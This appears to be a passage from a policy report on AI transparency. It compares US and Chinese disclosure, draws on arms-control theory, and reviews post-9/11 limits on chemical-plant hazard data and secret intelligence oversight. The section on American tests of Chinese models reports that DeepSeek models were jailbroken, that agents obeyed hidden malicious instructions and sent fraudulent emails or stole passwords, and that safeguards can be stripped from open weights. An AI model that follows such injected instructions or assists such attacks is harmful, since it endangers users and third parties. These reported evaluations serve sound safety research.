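China's rules are moving closer to addressing the risks that worry American lawmakers. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. But as The Standard notes, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Chinese officials may therefore know a lot about their developers, but citizens and foreigners see little of that information.

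State secrecy law makes it even harder to find out how the government uses AI. China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect in May 2024, covers defense, diplomacy, economic development, science and technology, and any other matter the secrecy authorities designate. Unlike American classification rules, it does not require that the government own, produce or control the information. The law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. People who collect such material also risk prosecution under China's broad espionage law.

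Even so, some of the Chinese military's purchases are public. In 2021 CSET used 343 procurement contracts to study which AI systems the military was buying. Such records show what the military wants to buy, but not how well the systems work.

### Open methods and missing risk reports

Chinese developers have often published more about their methods than American ones. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek disclosed that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A reader can therefore estimate the training compute:

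6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

American companies usually keep these numbers secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights. TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license. Anyone who downloads the weights can test the model in private, search for weaknesses and remove its safeguards. A foreign government can therefore learn and do more with the weights than with any safety framework or transparency report.

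However, a company that publishes its weights may say almost nothing about the model's risks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable model with public weights when it came out in June. Its developer, Z.ai, had advertised its coding ability but reported no benchmark results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in a test that involved developing ways to exploit software flaws.

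Some Chinese safety frameworks exist. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published one that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework.

The table compares the usual practice of leading developers in the two countries.

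| Type of information | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mostly secret, with exceptions such as OpenAI's gpt-oss | Often public |
| Design and training | Little detail | Often detailed technical reports |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Published summaries, which California requires | Few published results |
| Use by the state | Partly visible through contracts, Congress, courts and the press | Mostly secret, apart from some purchases |

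China may soon become less open about methods too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of them involve AI. The draft would restrict exports of core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. It exempts open-source technology that is already public.

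Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, even though the list was a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and interprets it as a way for the government to gather data before deciding what to license.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has already released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If other companies follow Alibaba, American agencies will lose their easiest way of examining Chinese models, and the objection that disclosure is one-sided will become more convincing.

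### When reassurance exposes too much

States sometimes want to reveal information to each other, for instance to prove that they are keeping an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why this often fails. In the paper's model, one state might build weapons and another wants proof that it is not. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state would rather comply, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

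Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. If inspections with more than a 40% chance of detecting cheating would also expose the state's weakest defenses, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If the state could safely allow inspections with up to an 80% chance of detection, anything between 60% and 80% would work.

Iraq was in the first situation after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow it. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programs the inspectors were looking for, but it could not prove this without exposing itself to that risk. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, because spies could count them without inspections.

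Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous when the weapon is small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. They say cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships. Advanced AI has the same problem, since one model can both repair software and attack it. The size of a computing cluster is easier to monitor from outside, but inspectors who wanted to know what a company did with an unreleased model would have to enter the building where the company also kept model weights, training methods and customers' data.

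According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are less risky for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because outsiders already know a lot about it and the sites hold few military secrets. This partly answers Wright. The United States has already been open, so each new disclosure does it less harm, whereas the same disclosure could reveal much more about China. The argument is also a reason for caution about plans like Arnold's to treat AI laboratories as strategic sites, because bringing military secrets into them would make a later agreement with China harder to verify.

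Coe and Vaynman's theory also gives some support to the objection. They study states that reveal information in exchange for restraint, while SB 53 requires disclosure whatever China does. The United States could therefore give away information it might have traded. But the summaries SB 53 requires would be of little use in bargaining because they are too general to prove compliance with an arms agreement.

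### Credibility and noise

Schultz accepts that democracies find it hard to hide their divisions but argues that this also makes their threats more credible. A government that expects the opposition to expose a bluff will bluff less often. When the opposition supports a threat, a foreign government has good reason to take it seriously, because the opposition was free to object. An autocrat who forces everyone to agree can't send this signal.

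Schultz tested the argument on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimated that becoming a democracy would make a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force, which fits the idea that democracies bluff less. He also found that other states were less likely to resist threats from democracies. But openness sometimes had costs. In crises such as Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936, British leaders thought domestic opposition would weaken a threat of force, and there is evidence that rival governments noticed the opposition too.

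The same reasoning could apply to statements about AI. If an American company announced that it had paused a dangerous training run, employees, journalists or a state attorney general could expose a lie. A Chinese company's announcement would carry less weight abroad, because a Chinese engineer who publicly contradicted it would take a much greater risk. Secrecy therefore puts China at a disadvantage whenever it wants others to believe its claims. But Schultz studied military crises, and nobody has shown that the effect is as strong for claims about AI models.

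The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord reached a gloomier conclusion after studying seven crises in which neither side wanted war, four of which led to war anyway. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that transparency often made matters worse by producing "noise", a mass of conflicting statements that a rival could choose from. Before the war of June 1967, the Israeli press reported both belligerent remarks and public disagreement about how to respond. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could find support in this coverage for what he already believed, and he assumed he could safely prolong the crisis.

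When two rival countries are both open, the noise of public debate can hurt both. In 1898 Britain and France nearly fought over the upper Nile valley, and newspapers in each country played up the other's most aggressive statements. Leaders kept the peace partly by talking in secret, although France still had to accept a humiliating defeat.

A disclosure mandate adds little to the confusion that public statements about American AI already create. An official in Beijing who believes that the United States wants AI mainly for military dominance can already find plenty of Americans who say so, including Aschenbrenner in his 2024 essay. A test result published with its methods and limits is harder to misread than an executive's boast. Withholding official documents can even add to the confusion, as when news outlets gave conflicting accounts of the White House's unpublished framework.

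Lord later argued, in a book described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, that some conflicts come from opposed interests rather than misunderstandings, and that accurate information about a weak state's forces may encourage a stronger one to attack. An AI laboratory's admission that its security is weak could similarly encourage an attack.

### American tests of Chinese models

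The United States can find weaknesses in Chinese models without waiting for their developers to disclose them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work, and in a simulation some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords as a result.

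Any company choosing a model could use these findings. DeepSeek could also use them to improve its safeguards, so publication helped a rival to some extent, but the American government evidently thought the warning mattered more.

Independent tests can also correct a developer's claims about its own model. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, released in 2026, suggested that it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. The gap was wider on tests whose questions were not public, as these scores show.

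| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, public programming tasks | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, CAISI's private programming test | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro may have been trained on some of the public questions, which could explain part of the difference, but PortBench could also be a harder test. Estimates of the gap vary. In August, after Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K3, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cited a possible gap of only three to six months.

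CAISI is hardly neutral, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted its 2025 evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute has published its own hacking tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which gives readers a second source.

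These evaluations were much easier because CAISI could download the weights and run the models on its own servers. It could not yet do this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of tests. They still found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. They published this four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders a little time to prepare.

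Outside tests cannot show how the Chinese military uses a model or what a company has not released. But for released models, the United States can make disclosure less one-sided by publishing more of its own findings about China. It gave up some of that advantage when CAISI halted its publications.

### When asymmetry is a reason to disclose less

China's secrecy usually makes no difference to how much damage an American disclosure would do. A diagram of a laboratory's security system would help Chinese hackers just as much if Chinese laboratories published theirs, and the deadlines of a government review would be almost useless to them even if China published nothing. Officials deciding whether to withhold either one should consider what a rival could do with it, which depends little on how much China discloses.

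One-sided disclosure does matter when a fact is useful because it can be compared with another. If an American company publishes exact scores for an unreleased model, Chinese officials can compare them with the secret scores of their own best model and learn who is ahead, but American officials can't. This is a reason to delay the scores or publish only a range, at least until outsiders can use the model.

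China's lower disclosure is also a poor reason for American secrecy when the information is mainly for Americans. Californians need to know whether a company keeps its safety promises, and they can't learn that from what China does or doesn't publish. The same applies when the United States wants to convince China of something, such as that an American model is under control, because a claim is more persuasive when critics can check it.

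Finally, a government might reasonably withhold detailed information about unreleased models or large training runs as a bargaining chip if China would offer the same in return, probably in confidence. Without a realistic prospect of such an exchange, secrecy only denies the information to Americans who could have used it. An official who defends secrecy on these grounds should therefore be able to name what China might trade for the information.

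## What happened when chemical hazard data were restricted after 9/11

AI transparency laws are too new to show whether withholding information about a hazard protects the public. The United States has a much longer record with chemical plants. In the 1990s it required them to describe their worst possible accidents, and since 1999 officials have restricted, restored and again removed access to parts of these documents. The officials feared terrorists rather than foreign intelligence services, but they made much the same argument as the one for keeping AI assessments secret.

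### What chemical plants had to report

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, six years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The amendments led to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Risk Management Program. It covers sites, such as a refinery or a waterworks that uses chlorine, that keep more than a set amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance. Each site must send the EPA a risk management plan. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the plan covers the site's accident history, prevention and emergency response programs, and a worst-case analysis.

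For a toxic gas, engineers assume that everything in the plant's largest tank escapes within ten minutes, in calm weather that keeps the gas concentrated. A tank holding 30 tons would release 3 tons a minute. The engineers calculate how far the gas could travel before it became too thin to cause most people lasting harm. They draw a circle of that radius around the plant, estimate how many people live inside it, and note whether it contains places such as schools and hospitals. A six-mile radius gives a circle of about 113 square miles, though the wind would carry the gas over only part of it.

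The plant must assume that any safeguard that needs power or people will fail. It does not have to estimate how likely such an accident is.

A plant's hazard analysis could help a school within range of a chemical release plan how to keep children safe indoors, but a terrorist could use a national collection of these analyses to find the plant with the most people in range.

### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

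The first plans were due on 21 June 1999, and the EPA had proposed putting the worst-case data online. Security officials objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets. On 5 August President Clinton signed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which blocked most public access to the worst-case data for up to a year while the government studied the risks.

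The Justice Department concluded in April 2000 that collecting the data in one place would help criminals find targets, even if each fact was already public. The EPA concluded that publishing the plans would probably make accidents rarer and less severe. Both conclusions could be true, so officials had to judge which effect was larger.

Their compromise, issued in August 2000, was to let people read paper copies in federal reading rooms. Visitors can see the worst-case data for every plant whose danger zone reaches where they live or work, and for a limited number of plants elsewhere. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, objected in *EPA Issues Worst Case Scenario Regulations* that the rule did not stop anyone from reposting the data and only made it hard to assemble. Making it hard to assemble was largely the aim, since the Justice Department was most worried about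 a complete collection.

The 1999 law also required plants to hold a public meeting by 5 February 2000, according to FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*. A local meeting is much more useful to neighbors than to an attacker comparing plants across the country.

After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA went further than the law required and took the rest of the risk management plans off its website. The EPA has since acknowledged that the law restricts only the worst-case data. People who wanted a plant's accident history then had to visit a reading room, ask state or local officials, or file a FOIA request.

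These routes work badly. The EPA admits that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. Local emergency planning committees are supposed to provide information about nearby chemicals, but in a 2023 survey, 1,236 of about 3,790 were inactive or of unknown status.

### Protection for voluntary reports

In November 2002 Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The act encourages companies to voluntarily tell the department about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and chemical plants. If a company asks for protection when it submits the information, the department must withhold it from FOIA requesters. State and local officials who receive a copy must also keep it from the public. A federal official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year and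 must be fired.

The Act also limits the use of these reports in lawsuits. Suppose a company reports in good faith that a hacker could open a valve at its plant, and a leak later injures a neighbor. The neighbor cannot use the report directly in a civil case without the company's written consent, but can still use evidence from other sources, such as the plant's maintenance records. A company also cannot avoid its other reporting duties by sending the information to Homeland Security first.

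Kolt and colleagues suggested a similar protection for AI developers' reports. The chemical industry's experience does not show whether such protection works, because outsiders cannot see the submissions or learn how many led anyone to fix a weakness.

### RAND's three tests

Federal agencies also withdrew maps and other location data after the attacks. In 2004 RAND published *Mapping the Risks*, a study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping service. It proposed that officials ask three questions before restricting public data:

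1. Is the information useful for choosing a target or planning an attack?
2. Is it unique, or could an attacker get it elsewhere, including by looking at the site?
3. Would the gain in security outweigh what the public would lose?

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and selected 629 datasets that seemed likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. They applied the first two tests to each one.

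| RAND's finding | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential for an attack | 0 | 0% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |

RAND deliberately looked for sensitive datasets, so the share across all federal location data was probably even smaller.

One of the datasets was the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, which lists the toxic chemicals that industrial sites release. RAND checked its information on an oil refinery in Marcus Hook, Pennsylvania, and found that many other sources offered the same or better information. In general, attackers could easily find a target's location but would struggle to find public details of its internal layout and security.

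Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets RAND identified, including all four that it rated both useful and unique. The other 35, about nine in ten of the removals, were of little or no significance to an attacker, so withdrawing them did little for security. RAND accepted that acting quickly may have been prudent but advised agencies to reconsider those 35 removals.

The study has important limits. RAND's own experts made the ratings, and they could not open two of the four most significant datasets, which were password-protected. They also did not test what an attacker could learn by combining datasets. RAND found no good way to measure what the public loses from a restriction, so the third test remains a matter of judgment. It warned that its results did not rule out that federal data could sometimes help an attacker.

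It is harder to decide whether to restrict worst-case analyses than the Toxics Release Inventory. A worst-case analysis would help an attacker compare targets because it gives the number of people a gas cloud could reach, which nobody can see from the road. But the EPA provides free software for the calculation, so an attacker who knew the chemical and the size of the tank could make a reasonable estimate.

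### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertilizer company in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to help fight the fire, and injured more than 260.

The company had filed a risk management plan that covered its ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list. A resident who read the plan in a reading room would have learned about a possible gas leak but not about a possible explosion.

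The ammonium nitrate was not a secret, however. A separate federal law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, requires companies to send inventories of hazardous chemicals to the state, the local planning committee and the fire department. Under that law, the company had reported having up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate for 2012. But it had not reported the chemical to Homeland Security's program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, the same program whose online tool a hacker entered in 2024.

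The federal Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that the building and storage bins were wooden, that there were no sprinklers, and that the firefighters had too little training to recognize the danger. The table sorts the main failures by cause.

| Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The risk management plan omitted ammonium nitrate | A gap in regulation |
| The company stored it in wooden bins without sprinklers | A gap in regulation |
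| Homeland Security did not know about the stock | The company did not report it, and officials did not notice |
| The firefighters did not expect an explosion | Nobody had turned the inventory into adequate training and plans |
| Residents could not get inventories from the state | Secrecy, but only from 2014 |

In May 2014, the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state health department could withhold chemical inventories from the public under a state homeland security law, because they might help someone make a weapon. Abbott suggested that residents could ask companies directly, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. The ruling made it harder for Texans to check whether another town had the same problem as West.

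Secrecy therefore did not cause the explosion at West. A 2017 chemical fire in Crosby, Texas, is a better but still uncertain example of secrecy causing harm. Hurricane Harvey flooded a plant owned by Arkema and cut the power to its refrigeration, so unstable chemicals caught fire. Arkema at first refused to release its full chemical inventory, citing security. Police officers who had driven through the fumes needed medical treatment, but nobody has shown that the inventory would have protected them.

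### Disclosure rules from 2017 to 2026

The explosion at West led President Obama to order a review of chemical safety, and the rules on disclosure have changed with each president since. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts four attempts to revise the Risk Management Program in ten years.

| Year | What the EPA did | Effect on public access |
|---|---|---|
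| 2017 | Required plants to answer requests for chemical hazard information within 45 days | Anyone could have asked |
| 2019 | Withdrew the duty before plants had to comply | Reading rooms, officials and FOIA requests remained |
| 2024 | Required plants to answer people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and opened an online data tool | Anyone could search most of the data, except worst-case analyses |
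| 2025 | Took the tool offline | The EPA no longer offered the data online |
| 2026 | Proposed ending the duty to answer requests and keeping the tool without its map | People could search only by county or plant name |

Plants do not have to comply with the 2024 duty until 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, so that duty is also untested.

The data tool covered nearly 12,000 sites. Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reported that the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked the EPA to remove the tool, citing security. They were also lobbying against other parts of the 2024 rule. The EPA shut the tool down late on a Friday in April 2025, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). The tool had been online for just over 13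 months and had never included the worst-case data that Congress restricted in 1999.

By then other people had copies. EDGI, a group that preserves environmental data, had collected the plans in late 2024 and offers them in *Risk Management Plans*. A coalition of environmental and health groups has published a map of the sites and nearby schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. An attacker can use these copies, so the removal fails RAND's uniqueness test for anything published before 2025. A fire chief who checks only the EPA's website finds less than before, and the archived plans will gradually go out of date.

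The EPA's 2026 proposal contains little evidence for the security argument. The EPA says it knows of no new data linking publication of the plans to crime. It also says the Toxics Release Inventory has made information about plants and chemicals easy to find without increasing security risks. Ending the duty to answer requests would save plants about $12.7 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per site. The agency also asked for comments on keeping the tool offline permanently, but warned that this could deprive emergency responders of critical information and violate FOIA.

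The EPA cites a database in which researchers found no terrorist attacks on the process industries in North America after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. This suggests that attacks are very rare, but it is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure because the worst-case data has never been freely available in one official database. The 13 months of the data tool are also too short a period to show much. If publication doubled the risk of an attack from one every 50 years to one every 25 years, the chance of seeing no attack in 13 months would fall only from about 98% to 96%.

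In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had deliberately set the fire at West, although the finding is disputed and nobody has been convicted. There is no evidence that an arsonist used a risk management plan.

It is just as hard to show that the restrictions made plants less safe. Accidents serious enough to report under the program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements As Key Questions*. The EPA cites this decline to argue that the stricter 2024 rules were unnecessary. The decline occurred while the plans were hard to obtain, so accidents can evidently become rarer without much public disclosure. But nobody knows whether accidents would have fallen faster if the plans had been online.

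In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule later in the year.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In both chemical safety and AI, companies know much more about a hazard than the public does. Officials in both fields worry that a complete collection of documents could reveal more than any single one. A company that opposes a disclosure on security grounds can also have a commercial reason to oppose it. RAND's tests are useful for AI because they require officials to consider each type of information separately. Officials would reach very different conclusions about a general safety commitment and a description of an unpatched weakness.

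But in about 90% of worst-case scenarios for toxic gases, the danger extends six miles or less, so the EPA could limit its 2024 disclosure rule to people nearby and still reach most of those at risk. In May 2026, a tank that threatened to explode near Los Angeles forced 50,000 residents to evacuate, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*. Officials knew roughly whom to warn because they knew where the tank was. An AI model that can attack computer networks could threaten a hospital on another continent, so a similar distance limit would miss some of the people who need a warning.

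Chemical hazards also stay much the same for years. If the location of a vulnerable tank is useful to an attacker today, it will probably still be useful in ten years, so a restriction has no obvious end date. An AI test result can be out of date within months, so a short delay in publishing is more reasonable for AI than for chemicals, and a permanent restriction is less reasonable.

The comparison is weakest for the methods used to build AI models. A rival that learns a new training method can use it to build its own model, but reading a worst-case analysis does not give anyone a chemical plant. Outsiders also cannot observe a training method, whereas the attackers RAND considered could often learn what they needed by looking. RAND's reassuring numbers are therefore of little help in judging whether developers could safely publish their methods. They are more relevant to the summaries that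 SB 53 requires, which do not have to include those methods.

West also shows how laws that send AI risk reports to officials could fail. The fertilizer company had told the state what it stored, but the firefighters did not know how dangerous the building was. Similarly, California's Office of Emergency Services could receive an accurate summary of an AI risk and fail to turn it into advice a hospital or power company could use.

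## Whether secret oversight can be held to account

Someone has to check that a regulator acts on the AI reports it receives in confidence, and the public can't do this because it doesn't see the reports. Democracies have had the same problem with their intelligence agencies for decades. They usually let a few legislators, judges and inspectors see the secrets on the public's behalf.

### What each American body can see and publish

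The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House of Representatives set up its own in 1977, after investigators found that the CIA and the FBI had spied on Americans. The President must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees hold closed hearings, employ staff with security clearances and write the bills that authorize the intelligence agencies' budgets.

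For the most sensitive covert operations, the President may brief only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two party leaders in each chamber and the most senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. They usually attend without staff, so they have no expert of their own to question the agency's account.

Senate rules let the intelligence committee vote to publish classified information, and if the President objects, the full Senate decides. The House intelligence committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but the President had agreed to it. Neither chamber is known to have overruled a president in this way.

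Inspectors general work inside the agencies. The CIA's inspector general can demand records, question staff and report to the intelligence committees. The CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the committees why.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs from outside the agencies that run them. No more than three of its five seats can go to the same party. Its members can read classified files, and the law requires them to work in public where possible.

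The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may monitor particular people in the United States. Since 2004 it has also ruled on whole collection programs. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the court's own lawyers looked for flaws in each application, but nobody argued the opposing side. Former judges told the Board that this worked well for individual warrants but that they would have liked to hear opposing views on new programs.

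| Body | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Most intelligence activities, though some covert operations go only to leaders | Reports, normally after the executive branch declassifies them | Funding, and the renewal of powers that expire |
| Surveillance court | The government's applications and its reports of violations | Opinions, after a classification review | Surveillance that needs its approval |
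| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | Unclassified versions of reports | Nothing directly |
| Oversight Board | Classified files on counterterrorism programs | Reports, after a classification review | Nothing directly |

### The telephone records program

In late 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls on the President's authority alone. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006, the surveillance court approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court then renewed its approval about every 90 days. By January 2014, 15 judges had found the program lawful on 36 occasions, according to the government's count in PBS's *FISA court reauthorizes NSA phone surveillance program*.

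But until August 2013, no judge had written an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the program. The first came 12 weeks after *The Guardian* revealed the program, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

The court did act on violations it heard about. By March 2009 the government had reported that 31 analysts had searched the records without realizing it, and that two others had searched for 280 foreign numbers without establishing the required suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. For six months the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it searched. But Walton let the collection continue, partly because officials had repeatedly told him it was vital to national security. He acknowledged that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program".

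Congress knew even less about the program when it extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Officials had given the intelligence committees a five-page paper to share with other members, which described the program in general terms but contained no legal analysis. Members had to read it in a secure room and leave their notes there, and their personal staff could not get the necessary clearance. In 2011 the House committee did not share the paper with the rest of the House. PCLOB therefore refused to treat the two extensions as evidence that Congress had approved the program.

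The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the program arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program, while the other two disagreed.

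The court had relied on sworn statements about the program's value, whereas the Board checked such claims against the results of investigations. This is good evidence that an independent body with access to secrets can find what other overseers have missed. But the Board began its study only after the leak, when 13 senators asked it for a public report.

In June 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection and provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court in significant cases. The court heard outside views that month before it ruled on a 180-day transition, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases update on NSA bulk collection program*. Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected to a suspect. The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates,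 as PCLOB later reported. The totals came from the government's annual statistics, which let the public follow the program's size without learning whom it targeted. The replacement program cost about $100 million and produced only one significant investigation before the NSA gave it up in 2019.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002. It told the two senior members of the Senate intelligence committee about its harsh interrogation methods that September, after it had started using them. It did not brief the other members until September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. Because the CIA had briefed only the committee's leaders, most members could not oversee the program for four years.

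The committee began a full study in 2009. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records in a building that the CIA provided. Their report, more than 6,700 pages long, found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly by the CIA's own standards. It also found that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about the program's results. The CIA admitted serious mistakes but maintained that the program had produced useful intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the main conclusions.

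The committee approved the report in December 2012 but took two more years to publish a 525-page summary, about 8% of the full report's length. In January 2014, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had acted improperly, and the CIA's director apologized. The two sides also argued for months over redactions. The CIA first blacked out about 15% of the summary, and about 7% was still blacked out in the published version.

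The rest of the report is still classified. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the public could not obtain it because it belonged to Congress, which FOIA does not cover. Legislators who reviewed AI companies in secret could likewise produce a report that the public could not obtain under FOIA.

### Secrets that the public can know about

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed a test for acceptable secrecy in his article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Some policies fail if officials carry them out in public, but citizens can still decide in advance whether they want them. Voters can approve of unmarked police cars, for example, without knowing which cars they are. Thompson would therefore allow a secret only if the decision to keep it is open to public debate. The telephone program failed this test because nobody reading Section 215 could have guessed that it covered nearly everyone's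 calls.

David Pozen's "Deep Secrecy" (2010) distinguishes deep secrets, which outsiders do not know exist, from shallow ones, where outsiders know that officials are withholding a particular fact. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is a fairly shallow secret. Executive Order 14409 announced that there would be a threshold, so critics can object to it and Protect Democracy could sue for the rules around it. The review of a particular model can be a much deeper secret, since neither the government nor the company has to confirm that it took place.

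Rahul Sagar is more pessimistic in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He argues that legislators and judges depend on the executive branch for their information, and that because they work in secret, the public can't tell whether they are doing their job. In a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the telephone program, but he couldn't correct Clapper without disclosing classified information.

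Sagar concludes that leaks are often the only effective check, although leakers and journalists are not accountable to the public either. Snowden's leak, for example, led to the 2015 reforms, but he also took many documents about foreign intelligence that had little to do with Americans' privacy.

AI adds a technical obstacle. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes how governments use hard-to-understand AI systems in national security decisions that are already secret. According to a review by Patel (2025), Deeks's main question is how to hold the executive branch accountable for this use. In a talk reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said the United States would need AI to respond to cyberattacks faster than people can, but warned that a clash between automated cyber tools could turn into a full conflict almost by accident.

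Secrecy can cause failures even when officials act in good faith. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* points out that it can encourage sloppiness and groupthink. Judge Walton could at least learn from a list of searches which ones had broken his rules. But the files on an AI model may not show how it will behave in a new situation, so its overseers would have to test it themselves.

### Overseers whom a president can remove

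The Oversight Board has often been unable to work. It had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its first chairman took office a week before the Snowden stories began. It lost its quorum again in 2017, after members hurried to finish several classified reports, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democrats, one of whom already planned to leave. Beth Williams, a Republican, is the only remaining member, and the Board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot open or close projects, but its staff can continue work the Board approved earlier, according to The Record.

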